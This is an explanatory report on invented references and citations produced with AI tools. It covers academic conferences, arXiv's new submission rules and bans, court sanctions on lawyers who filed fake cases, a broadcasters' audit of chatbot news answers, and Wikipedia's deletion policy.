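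Reviewers have little time to check references. The median paper in the language conferences had 39 references. At two minutes each, one reviewer would need 78 minutes to look them all up. NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions, and if those had similar reference lists, checking each list once would have taken about 28,000 hours of unpaid work. Sakai and colleagues add that conferences have lowered the qualifications they require of reviewers, assign them papers on unfamiliar topics, and may reject a reviewer's own submissions if the reviews are late.

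More reviewers would not help much, since reviewers who all skip the reference list will all miss the same errors. Papers with invented references can also get high ratings. Ansari cites another GPTZero analysis, of papers under review for the 2026 ICLR conference, in which some of these papers had average ratings of 8 out of 10.

These audits cover accepted papers, so they show only the errors that reviewers missed. They are still a strong reason to have someone other than the reviewers check citations. Ansari wants conferences to run every submission through a citation checker, as many already do for plagiarism, and to let authors correct their reference lists before review begins.

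A person would have to check the flagged references. Of the papers in which Sakai and colleagues flagged a single reference, only 5% contained an invented one, compared with 77% of the papers with four or more flags. A conference that investigated only the second group would save time but find just 59 of the 295 affected papers.

Denny and colleagues confirmed only 30 of their 464 candidates as invented. In another part of their study, the most common cause of a suspicious author list was an error in the publisher's database, even though the paper was correct. An automatic penalty based on such data would punish many careful authors.

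### arXiv's four measures

arXiv faces the problem at a larger scale and with fewer people per paper. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, the server's announcement of its latest rule. The last of these months also produced almost 9,000 support requests for staff and moderators. Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* puts the number of volunteer moderators at between 150 and 300, which works out at roughly 135 to 270 papers each that month.

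The preprint server arXiv tightened its rules four times in about a year. In late 2025 it stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. Review articles summarise other people's research, which a language model can do in minutes. The Decoder reported that many of the review articles submitted were little more than annotated bibliographies.

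An arXiv rule of 21 January 2026 requires newcomers to get an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field. Previously, an email address at a university or other reputable institution was enough for a first submission. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that Ralph Wijers, then chair of arXiv's editorial council, described the change as an attempt to reduce fraudulent submissions.

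In May, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked output from a language model. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that the threshold is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Such evidence includes references to papers that do not exist and comments that a chatbot left in the text, such as a reminder to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. A detection program looks for suspect papers, and readers can report any it misses.

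Sigurðsson said that suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after a year, but that before arXiv lifts all restrictions, they will in a number of cases have to make submissions, typically three, that a reputable journal or conference has already reviewed.

The latest rule, in force since 1 October 2026, limits each person to two submissions per calendar month. According to The Insider's explanation of the new cap, a separate limit of three papers awaiting a decision dates from 2024. Rejected papers count toward the monthly cap because moderators had to spend time on them. A paper with several authors counts only against the person who uploads it.

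Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, attributed the cap to a fairly small proportion of authors who were submitting many poor papers (quoted in Gault, 2026). These papers took up so much of the moderators' time that other people's work could wait for days or weeks. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and decides on a reasonable submission rate for authors who use AI.

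Submissions have continued to rise. arXiv received 270,685 between January and September 2026, which Xataka reports was 30% more than in the same months of 2025. In October, the first month of the cap, submissions reached a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was about 4% more than in September, compared with an average monthly increase of about 3% over the previous two years. One month is too short to judge the cap's effect, and submissions might have been higher without it. The cap also affects only people who would otherwise have submitted more than two papers, and it is aimed more at moderators' workload than at false references.

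The cap on submissions may do little to reduce invented references. Most appear one or two to a paper, in papers that look normal, and an author who submits one such paper a year will never reach the limit. The cap would matter more if a few people were producing many of these papers, and the rapid rise in output among authors with invented references suggests that some authors are.

### Objections and replies

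Research-integrity specialists welcomed arXiv's ban in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) but warned that it might be impossible to police at arXiv's scale. Sigurðsson says there are plenty of possible tools. Testing them and building them into a working system is the hard part, since they soon go out of date as AI improves and users adapt to arXiv's measures.

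A detection program can deter people without finding every case. An author who thinks there is one chance in ten of losing access for a year may well spend an hour checking references. But authors have to believe the risk is real, and they have little reason to while a server still lets most invented references through.

Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) raises a related question about arXiv's purpose. arXiv exists to share research quickly and freely, and checking quality was never part of its mission. Each new rule makes it more like a journal. The rules for review articles and for some reinstated authors go further by requiring peer review before posting. Many invented references survive peer review, so a journal's acceptance is poor evidence that an author has checked the reference list.

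arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible for the whole paper, which is harder to defend as a rule for every case. A statistician who contributed one analysis could lose access because a colleague pasted in an invented reference. Sigurðsson answers that the rule applies only to people who agreed to be listed. Adding someone without their knowledge is serious misconduct, which arXiv would generally refer to the institutions involved. arXiv would leave collaborations with thousands of members to find and punish whoever posted the paper, though it might also suspend that person.

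These exceptions protect people whose names others have misused and members of very large teams. They do not help the statistician, who agreed to be an author and trusted a colleague with the references. The argument for holding the statistician responsible is that it gives every author a reason to check the references, or at least to ask who has. Larger teams have a lower rate of invented references, which is consistent with the idea that more authors means more checking but does not prove it.

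Sakai and colleagues argue that an invented reference should not by itself lead to an immediate penalty, because the author may have copied it in good faith from Google Scholar, a reference manager or another paper. For example, Ansari found that one of the NeurIPS references had already appeared in the first version of an earlier preprint, whose authors later corrected it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only because other papers cite the works listed, so an author who looks up an invented reference there may find what looks like confirmation.

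An honest mistake of this kind is still a failure to open the source. Anyone who had tried to read the paper would have found that it did not exist. The objection is stronger on the size of the penalty. A year without arXiv may do little harm to an established professor, whose collaborators can post their joint work. It could do great harm to a doctoral student looking for a first job, and authors with few or no publications are the most likely to have invented references. arXiv's response is to set a high threshold for the penalty, and it says it is enforcing existing standards more consistently, not creating a new offence.

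The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around arXiv's submission cap by having different members upload their papers. arXiv could prevent this by counting every paper against all its authors, but a senior scientist with ten active students would then reach the cap almost at once.

### Rules at journals and conferences

Publishers have adopted their own penalties, which Denny and colleagues summarise. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society that publishes many computing journals and proceedings, says it may retract a paper over integrity problems caused by AI. Some computing education venues now list fabricated references as grounds for desk rejection, where an editor rejects a paper without sending it to reviewers. One journal bars authors from resubmitting work that contained fabricated references.

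Desk rejection has an advantage over retraction because it happens before anyone else can cite the paper. It also does less harm to an innocent author, who can correct the reference list and submit to another journal. But the option to resubmit makes desk rejection a weak deterrent if the next journal does not check references.

People also disagree about whether an invented reference is misconduct or carelessness. David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini argue that it may amount to research misconduct when references serve as data. In a systematic review, for example, the collected studies are the evidence, so an invented study would be much like an invented patient in a trial. An invented citation does less damage when it supports a point in an introduction that every reader already accepts.

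Denny and colleagues propose that authors cite only what they have personally checked, that conferences check high-risk cases, and that publishers correct the faulty records that cause false alarms. This gives the main duty to authors, who can do it with the least effort. An author who has read a source can confirm in seconds that it exists, while a reviewer has to search for it.

### Whether the penalties work

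The large audits cannot show whether arXiv's ban has made authors more careful, because their data predate the penalties. Zhao's estimates run to August 2025, and the NeurIPS and language-conference papers also date from 2025 or earlier. The biomedical audit stops in early 2026, and Denny and colleagues took their data from the publisher on 1 April 2026. arXiv announced its ban in May. The audits do show that the older safeguards were failing, which is a reason to try something else.

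The number of suspensions would be useful to know, but Sigurðsson did not give it in his July interview. He did mention several instances in which someone had posted a paper in a collaboration's name without its approval. Even a full count would be hard to interpret, because few suspensions could mean either that authors are careful or that detection is poor.

A better test would repeat Zhao's count on papers submitted after May 2026 and compare arXiv with a server without a ban. If invented references fell on arXiv but kept rising on the other server, the ban would be the likely cause. The count should include rejected papers, because better screening could reduce the number of invented references that readers see without changing what authors submit.

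A study of the ban should also look at how authors complied. Someone who fears a ban can run a citation checker and delete whatever it flags without reading the remaining sources. Zhao and colleagues believe that invented references are a less common problem than real papers cited for claims they do not make. A researcher could draw a random sample of references from before and after the ban, open each source and record whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

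## The record in the courts

Since 2023, lawyers and people representing themselves have cited invented cases in a growing number of court filings, even though a false citation should be more likely to be caught in a court than in a journal. In the United States, lawyers who sign a filing vouch for its contents, and anyone with access to a legal database can look up the earlier decisions it cites. The other side has a motive to find mistakes, because exposing an invented precedent weakens the opposing argument. Judges can punish whoever signed the filing. They often explain in public how the errors got through, so these failures are unusually well documented.

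### Fines, standing orders and certification

Mata v. Avianca, a lawsuit against an airline in federal court in New York, first brought the problem to national attention. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT to write a brief and didn't check its citations. Some of the cited cases did not exist, and the lawyers then tried to hide where the citations had come from. In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty, finding that two lawyers had consciously avoided the truth and made misleading statements to the court.

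The judge relied on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. By signing a filing, a lawyer certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments rest on existing law or serious reasons for changing it. In Park v. Kim (2024), the federal appeals court that covers New York said the rule requires lawyers, at a minimum, to read the authorities they cite, which also confirms that the authorities exist.

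Individual judges added their own standing orders, which are instructions that apply to every case they hear. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports more than 100 judges' orders on AI, ranging from bans on AI-generated filings to requirements to disclose any use of AI. By August 2026 there were 797 court orders on the use of AI in filings, according to Sugar (2026) in *A Spoonful Of Sugar*. A lawyer who practises in several courts may have to follow a different rule in each.

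Some states have adopted or proposed rules that require filers to certify their citations, whatever tool produced them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Florida amended its court rules in 2026 to require filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes similar proposals in California and Texas. California's State Bar wants to require lawyers to verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate. The Texas proposal would have signers state that their citations, quotations and descriptions of holdings (what a court decided) are not fabricated.

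Penalties have also become more varied. Rodriguez found Rule 11 fines of $250 to $7,500 on individual lawyers, and some judges imposed no sanction on lawyers who had unknowingly cited fake cases. Larger sums often come from fee awards, which make the offender pay the other side's legal costs. Judges also refer lawyers to the bar, which licenses and disciplines them, or order them to take courses. The examples below come from Sugar, National Law Review's *Don't Let Your Lawyer's AI Problem Become Yours* and Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

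| Case | Consequences |
|---|---|
| People v. Crabill (Colorado, 2023) | Suspension for a year and a day, of which the lawyer served 90 days |
| In re Martin (Illinois) | $5,500 penalty and attendance in person at a conference session on the dangers of AI |
| In re Jackson Hospital (Alabama) | Loss of permission to appear in the case; the lawyer's firm paid over $55,000 of the other side's fees |
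| Couvrette v. Wisnovsky (Oregon, 2025–26) | $110,204, the largest sum involving an American lawyer that Vaquill found |
| Lnu v. Blanche (Ninth Circuit, 2026) | $2,500 for each lawyer and a six-month suspension from practice before that court |
| Barteca v. Tacobarn (Connecticut, 2026) | $3,500 penalty and a referral to the bar |

A lawyer's conduct after an error is found can matter as much as the error. Crabill discovered the problem before his hearing, told nobody and then falsely blamed an intern. In Couvrette, lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases had supposedly supported, which the court called a cover-up. In Fletcher v. Experian, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming.

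### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

A lawyer's failure to check can also lose a client's case. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Failla describes in detail how this happened. Flycatcher, a toy company, had sued several sellers in New York for trademark infringement. In June 2025 Steven Feldman, the lawyer for one seller, Affable Avenue, filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claims.

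Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, looked up the citations. He found at least 13 cases that did not exist and eight real ones that did not contain the words Feldman had quoted. Two days after the filing, MacMull emailed Feldman a list of the errors and asked him to withdraw the brief. Feldman replied that he had given up an expensive database subscription and could not verify some citations. He asked MacMull to check a corrected draft, and claimed to have told the court about the problem when he had not. MacMull then told the court.

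Judge Katherine Polk Failla ordered Feldman to explain why she should not punish him. He submitted his response a day late. It included a long quotation from *Fahrenheit 451* and a passage on the scribes of ancient Assyria, and it attributed to the Mata ruling a quotation that came from an online article about the ruling. The judge warned him that using new technology did not excuse him from verifying his cases. In August, while waiting for a hearing, he submitted a proposed reply brief that cited another nonexistent case. He had apparently meant to cite a real case with a similar name, which he had cited correctly earlier in the lawsuit.

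At the hearing, when the judge said that a quarter of his cases were invented, Feldman corrected her, saying it was 14 out of 60. He testified that he had found cases through Google and then put the brief through three rounds of review by AI programs, and he suggested that the programs had introduced the errors. He had not checked the citations himself. He knew of a law library with free access to the main legal databases, but said he "didn't have the time" to go.

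Failla did not believe that the reviews had introduced the errors. She concluded that AI had invented the cases and that Feldman had failed to verify them. She added that he would have broken Rule 11 even if his account were true, because he had submitted cases without reading them. Sugar describes a similar failure in Booker v. U.S. Bank, in which a man representing himself consulted four AI platforms and still filed four invented citations. Using several programs does not replace opening the case, though it may give an impression of thorough checking.

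On 5 February 2026 Failla entered default judgment against Affable, meaning Affable lost without a decision on its arguments. She had weighed five factors: bad faith, harm to others, whether there was a pattern, whether Feldman had corrected the errors, and whether he was likely to repeat them. In October she awarded MacMull $38,877.59 in fees and costs, which Feldman must pay personally, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026).

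The default judgment is the hardest part of the outcome to defend, because it penalised a client who had not written the briefs. The law generally binds clients to what their lawyers do, because otherwise the other side would bear the consequences of misconduct by a lawyer it did not choose. But a company that hires a lawyer can seldom tell whether the citations are real, and penalising the company does little to make lawyers more careful unless they expect clients to sue them or leave.

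### Charlotin's database

The best-known record of these cases is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris. It includes decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on content invented by AI, and some in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. It excludes mere allegations of invented content and is not meant to count every false citation.

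The database had 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By June 2026 it had about 1,600 from 35 countries, The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports. Its own page listed 2,184 on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States.

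Vaquill downloaded the data two days later and sorted the American entries. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Most of the lawyers' entries do not identify the tool. Of the 117 that do, about 57 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, 14 mention Claude, and roughly 30 to 40 mention products sold to lawyers. These counts are weak evidence of which tool is safest, because a widely used tool will appear often even if it seldom makes mistakes.

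Not every entry records a punishment. Among the 50 newest entries in late January 2026, Charlotin recorded a warning in 21 and a fine or an order to pay costs in only five. In one of the others, a citation to a nonexistent case had come from Bloomberg Law, an established research service. The judge refused to impose sanctions because the lawyer had been neither reckless nor dishonest.

The rise in recorded cases does not show whether lawyers have become more careless, because the number of filings written with AI has grown too. If lawyers filed 10,000 AI-assisted briefs one year and 100,000 the next, and the share containing an invented case fell from 2% to 0.5%, the number of bad briefs would still rise from 200 to 500. Nobody knows how many filings are AI-assisted. Rodriguez cites a 2025 survey in which 54% of lawyers at private American firms said they used generative AI for work, but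 that figure does not measure how many briefs they wrote with it.

Detection has probably improved as well. Judges and opposing lawyers now know to look for invented cases, and Charlotin has built a program that checks references. Reporting has grown as the database has become better known, because readers send him decisions he has missed. *Commit or Abstain?* gives slightly later figures for what appears to be the same database, in which 1,264 of 2,203 matters date from 2026. The other 939 are from earlier years, and that is at least 200 more than the whole database contained in the last days of 2025, so a substantial part of its growth in 2026 came from adding older cases.

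Better models have not eliminated the problem. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT's default model for free users on 92 legal drafting requests. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were invented or attached to the wrong case. The figure fell to 1.23% for a 2024 version of GPT-4o, but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document and chose less famous ones, which are harder to verify. The experiment did not include models from 2026, which may do better.

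### Do sanctions deter?

Rodriguez argues that current sanctions have failed, citing the invented cases that lawyers kept filing after Mata. The Fifth Circuit (2026) was similarly discouraged in its Fletcher ruling, writing that the problem "shows no sign of abating" despite news stories, training and judges' warnings. But lawyers might have filed even more invented cases without the sanctions, so a rising total can't show whether the sanctions failed unless someone can estimate what it would otherwise have been.

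Some individuals clearly were not deterred. Feldman kept going after several warnings. The lawyer in the Jackson Hospital case responded to a ruling about her false quotations with a motion that contained more invented citations. NYSBA's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* describes another case in which the defence filed more than half of its fabricated cases after learning of the problem. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* reports that a court in Illinois sanctioned a partner at a large firm whom another court had already punished for the same thing. These people are a biased sample, however, because a lawyer who becomes careful after one warning does not reappear in the record.

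Fines may have little effect because checking a brief can cost more than the expected fine. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 lawyers' entries, with a median of $3,000. If checking a brief takes two hours of a lawyer's time, worth $600, and skipping the check carries a 1 in 100 chance of a $3,000 fine, the expected fine is only $30. On money alone, checking would break even only if the fine rose to $60,000 or the chance of paying it rose to one in five. This calculation leaves out embarrassment, lost clients and the risk of suspension, which may worry a lawyer more than the fine does. Still, it suggests that courts could gain more by catching more errors than by modestly raising fines.

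Most of the American entries do not involve lawyers. Someone who represents herself in a single dispute has no licence to lose and may never have heard of Mata. Liu and colleagues note that such people often lack access to commercial databases and do not know that AI can invent cases. A warning on the court's filing page might help them more than a heavier penalty for someone else.

Nobody keeps a central record of sanctions imposed by American courts. Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* proposes that the federal judiciary publish totals, partly to find out whether larger sanctions or disclosure orders deter offences. Records that followed individual lawyers could show how many offend again after a warning, a fine or a course. But they would cover only lawyers who were caught, and judges probably give the harshest penalties to the worst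 offenders, who may be the most likely to reoffend.

To measure deterrence, researchers would need to check the citations in a random sample of filings, including unchallenged ones. Many federal courts assign new cases to judges at random, so judges who require certification should receive otherwise similar filings to those received by judges in the same court who do not. A lower rate of invented cases in filings before the judges who require it would be good evidence that certification works. The comparison might understate the benefit, because a lawyer who learns to check citations for one judge may do it for all of them.

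Software could check citations first, before people review them. In tests by Liu and colleagues, an agent running on GPT-5 with access to legal search tools found 84.4% of the citation errors in 1,300 short passages. The researchers had planted most of these errors. The agent reliably spotted nonexistent cases but caught only 52.8% of wrong page references. Judging from its overall scores, only about four in ten of its flags were correct, so people would have to confirm the errors before anyone published an error rate or accused a lawyer.

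### The opponent as a check

MacMull, a co-defendant's lawyer, checked Feldman's brief without being asked. Opposing lawyers have a stronger motive to check, but they don't always find the errors. In Dec v. Mullin (March 2026), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, dealt with a brief that cited two nonexistent cases and included a false quotation. The errors were in the section on the standard of review, which states how closely an appeals court examines the decision below. Lawyers often reuse such text from one brief to the next, and opponents have little reason to dispute it.

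At the hearing, the lawyer who filed the brief, a former chief federal immigration judge, denied using AI. She later wrote to the court that she had copied the passage from another brief, which she could no longer find, and apologised for not verifying it, according to *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI-Generated Hallucinations Appear* (National Law Review, 2026). The judges admonished her but went no further. *7th Circ. Scolds Ex-Judge For Citing Fake Cases In Brief* (Bott, 2026) reports that they found her denial "plausible". If AI did invent the cases, a lawyer who had never used it could still have passed them on, much as researchers copy invented references from earlier papers.

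The court also faulted the lawyers on the other side for missing the fake citations. Hoffee and Berman (2026), in *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations*, think the ruling may be a step towards a duty to catch an opponent's invented cases. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* goes further and calls checking an opponent's citations a professional obligation. Opponents know the dispute and must read the brief anyway, so they can often find an error before a busy judge relies on it.

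The objection is that such a duty makes a client who has done nothing wrong pay for hours of looking up cases because the other side was careless. Establishing that a case does not exist can take longer than finding a real one, because the searcher has to rule out a typing error or a gap in the database. The burden would be heaviest for a person representing themselves against a large firm that files long briefs.

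Fee awards answer part of this objection, since the offender may have to repay whoever found the errors, as Feldman must repay MacMull. But an opponent who checks a brief and finds nothing wrong usually recovers nothing for that work. Courts can also withhold a fee award from a lawyer who missed a fake, which gives opponents a reason to check without treating them as offenders. The ABA Journal quotes a lawyer's warning that people who fail to check may not get the relief they ask for, even if they escape sanctions.

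Dec may also have led to lighter penalties for lawyers who file false citations. In May, a federal judge in Indiana cut one such penalty from a recommended $7,500 to $2,000, pointing to recent guidance from the Seventh Circuit, according to Konnath (2026), in *Bad AI Citation Sanction Slashed Amid 7th Circ. Guidance*. But in June the Seventh Circuit fined another lawyer $5,000 for two briefs that Sawicki (2026), in *7th Circ. Fines Deported Migrant's Atty For ChatGPT Misuse*, describes as full of quotations and cases invented by ChatGPT.

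### Errors in judges' own rulings

When both sides miss an invented case, the judge may miss it too. According to the ABA Journal, a California appeals court imposed even stricter penalties in March 2026 after neither the opposing lawyers nor the trial court had noticed AI hallucinations. Judges and their staff can also introduce errors when they use AI. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* reports that, of 1,345 incidents one tracker had recorded by April 2026, 16 involved judges, 509 involved lawyers, and 803 involved people representing themselves.

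The small number of false citations found in rulings is weak evidence that judges are more careful than litigants. There are far fewer judges than litigants, and people find a false citation in a ruling only if somebody questions the ruling. The losing side has a strong reason to look, but an appeal may cost more than the case is worth, and the winning side has little reason to report an error that helped it. Rule 11 penalties apply to lawyers and parties, not to judges.

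An invented precedent is also more dangerous in a ruling than in a brief. A lawyer who later finds the ruling in a database will correctly conclude that it is genuine, and may repeat its account of the invented case. To discover the error, the lawyer would have to look up the authorities the ruling cites as well as confirm that the ruling exists.

*Commit or Abstain?* notes that California requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address hallucinated output. A court could hold its own drafts to the standard judges apply to lawyers by having someone other than the writer open every cited case before the judge signs. This would add work for courts that already spend time investigating other people's citations.

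### Disclosure or a general duty

Supporters of disclosure rules want to prevent errors instead of waiting to punish them. Raymond Brescia, a law professor whose work Rodriguez discusses, expects sanctions to deter some errors but argues that courts also need measures that apply before errors occur. A disclosure form reminds people of the risk while they can still check the brief, and could help a judge decide which filings need a closer look. It also reaches people without lawyers, who are unlikely to read court rulings about AI.

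The form becomes less useful as more people use AI, because a judge learns little from a box that nearly every lawyer ticks. Lawyers may also be unsure what counts as AI use, since the established research services now include AI features. Careful users may fear that disclosure will make a judge distrust a sound brief, while someone who intends to hide invented cases can leave the box empty. In Dec, if the lawyer's account was true, she had no AI use to disclose, so a disclosure rule would not have led anyone to the two invented cases.

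A general duty to verify avoids these problems because it applies however the lawyer found the citation. The Fifth Circuit considered an AI-specific certification rule but declined to adopt it. Lawyers were already responsible for what they signed, and a duty that does not mention AI will not go out of date when the tools change. But a general duty did not prevent the rise in invented cases, since Rule 11 required a reasonable inquiry throughout.

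Rodriguez would therefore keep the general duty but make it easier to enforce. A party that asks for Rule 11 sanctions must usually first give the other side 21 days to withdraw the filing. He would remove this protection for invented authorities, so that lawyers could not file unchecked work and withdraw it only if someone noticed. But the protection encourages quick corrections, and without it a lawyer who discovered a mistake might have more reason to hide it. Rodriguez would also let judges act on their own initiative without finding bad faith, a finding some courts now require.

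Florida's rule falls between the two approaches. It requires filers to make a specific promise about their citations, however they found them, so it would cover the copied passage in Dec. It is less clear whether "accurately cited" covers a real case that does not support the argument. The Texas proposal is more explicit because it includes holdings. Both still rely on the filer's signature, which Feldman had also put on his briefs.

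Courts could ask filers to link to each cited decision in a public database. Filers can't easily supply a working link to the right case without checking that it exists, and a clerk or opponent could open the link in seconds. For now, such a rule would be unfair to people citing decisions that only paid services carry. Liu and colleagues recommend wider public access to legal data, which would help both those who file citations and those who check them.

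## Audits and rules in newsrooms, Wikipedia and software projects

Broadcasters, Wikipedia and software projects have relied more on public audits, quick deletion and changes to what they reward than on penalties. A judge can fine a lawyer by name for citing an invented case, but broadcasters cannot fine the companies whose chatbots misreport their news. Wikipedia and software projects receive much of their material from people who use pseudonyms and can open a new account after a ban.

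### The broadcasters' audit of AI assistants

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC led the audit in which journalists at 22 organisations examined more than 3,000 chatbot answers. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that each organisation put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions came from real audience searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each prompt also asked the assistant to use the organisation's own reporting where possible.

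The journalists graded the answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They looked at accuracy, sourcing, context, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, and whether it added opinions that its source did not contain. They rated each point as "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead a reader. Project staff then checked the evidence for every significant issue.

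Of the 2,709 answers to the shared questions, 45% had at least one significant issue, and 81% had at least a minor one. The table shows how often each assistant's answers had significant issues. The last column covers only answers that contained direct quotations.

| Assistant | Any kind | Sourcing | Context | Quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 10% | 11% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 23% | 4% |
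| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 13% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 10% | 11% |

The 45% is the share of answers with a significant issue, not the share that were false. An answer with no direct link to a source counted even if every fact in it was right. Gemini's poor result comes mostly from sourcing, since all four assistants had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of answers.

Some of the errors would be serious in a news story. Asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity made up two quotations and altered a third. Copilot named Francis as the current pope in the same answer that gave the date of his death. Results also varied by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

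The journalists did not grade ordinary news articles in the same way, so the audit cannot show how much worse the assistants were than a reporter in a hurry. Broadcasters also compete with chatbots for audiences and want more control over how AI companies use their work. Hiding the assistants' names stopped graders from favouring one product, but they could still have been strict with all of them.

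The BBC had run a smaller test in December 2024, so the results can be roughly compared over time. The share of answers the BBC received with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. The share with significant accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%. The first test used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones, so the comparison may understate the improvement. But the second test probably included fewer developing stories, which are difficult for assistants, and this would have made the test easier.

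The broadcasters do not appear to have repeated the full audit in 2026, although the EBU had said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Time is an obvious obstacle, because journalists reported that checking a single answer could take several hours. Full Fact's ten-week test in 2026 also found chatbots giving outdated facts as current, but it used different questions and grading, so its results cannot be used to extend the BBC's trend.

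Developers can use an audit to find out what to fix. The EBU published a toolkit listing error types in detail, and its members pressed regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity. They also joined other media groups in a campaign called "Facts In: Facts Out", which asks AI companies to take more responsibility for how they handle news, according to the German broadcaster DW. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reports that Reuters asked the companies for comment on the findings, but an audit cannot oblige them to answer or to change their products. The broadcasters want the companies to publish their own results regularly for each language and market, which would shift some of the testing to the people who can correct the faults.

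### When a newsroom publishes the text

A newsroom that uses AI in its own work is responsible for the result. It can assign a reporter or editor to check the text and open every source. It can also tell readers how it used AI and publish corrections.

The altered quotation in Perplexity's answer shows what each of these checks can do. A union leader had told the BBC that her members couldn't afford "savage pay cuts", and Perplexity changed her words to "drastic pay reductions". The replacement reads well and means nearly the same thing, so an editor who read only the draft would have no reason to question it. A reporter who opened the BBC article would see the difference at once. A note that AI had helped with the story would leave the false quotation in place, and general warnings of this kind had little effect in experiments with readers. A correction would fix the article but might never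 reach people who had already read it.

The EBU claims in its report that news organisations, unlike AI assistants, have robust processes for finding and correcting errors. This is the broadcasters' own assessment, which the audit did not test. The reporter who lost his job in 2026 had published fabricated quotations generated by a model, so at least one newsroom's checks failed before publication. Dismissing him may make other reporters more careful, but to prevent a repeat, an editor would also have to ask where each quotation came from before the story appeared.

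### Wikipedia's move from clean-up to prohibition

Wikipedia's volunteers usually see a text after its author has added it to the encyclopedia. In 2023 they judged a ban on AI "too harsh" because the tools could make editors more productive, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence in Wikimedia projects*. That year, some of them set up WikiProject AI Cleanup to help remove poor machine-written material.

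Wikipedia editors normally need to reach a consensus in a seven-day discussion to delete an article, as heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* explains, while a chatbot can write one in a minute. In August 2025, editors of the English edition therefore extended speedy deletion, which they already used for vandalism and advertising, to machine-written pages that nobody had reviewed. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* reports that an administrator can now delete such a page quickly if it meets certain criteria.

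A Wikipedia page can qualify for speedy deletion if it contains wording meant for the chatbot's user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", or a clearly wrong citation, to a work that does not exist or is unrelated to the subject. 404 Media gives the example of a paper on a beetle species cited in an unrelated article. An editor can confirm either sign in minutes, and both suggest that whoever posted the page had not read it properly.

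Editors also look for stylistic signs such as too many dashes, words like "moreover", promotional adjectives and curly quotation marks. These are much weaker evidence, because many people write that way and word processors insert curly quotation marks automatically. *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* reports that these signs alone do not justify deletion.

Wiki Education, a charity that helps students and academics write for Wikipedia, uses an automatic detector called Pangram with similar caution. Pangram flagged 178 of the 3,078 new articles that people in the charity's programmes had created since 2022, or about 6%. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* explains that staff did not object to AI text if it was accurate. In 2026 the charity was automatically emailing participants whose edits Pangram flagged, but it treated a flag as a reason to look closer, not as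 proof, according to its *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026). A student wrongly flagged therefore gets an unwelcome email, which does far less harm than losing an article.

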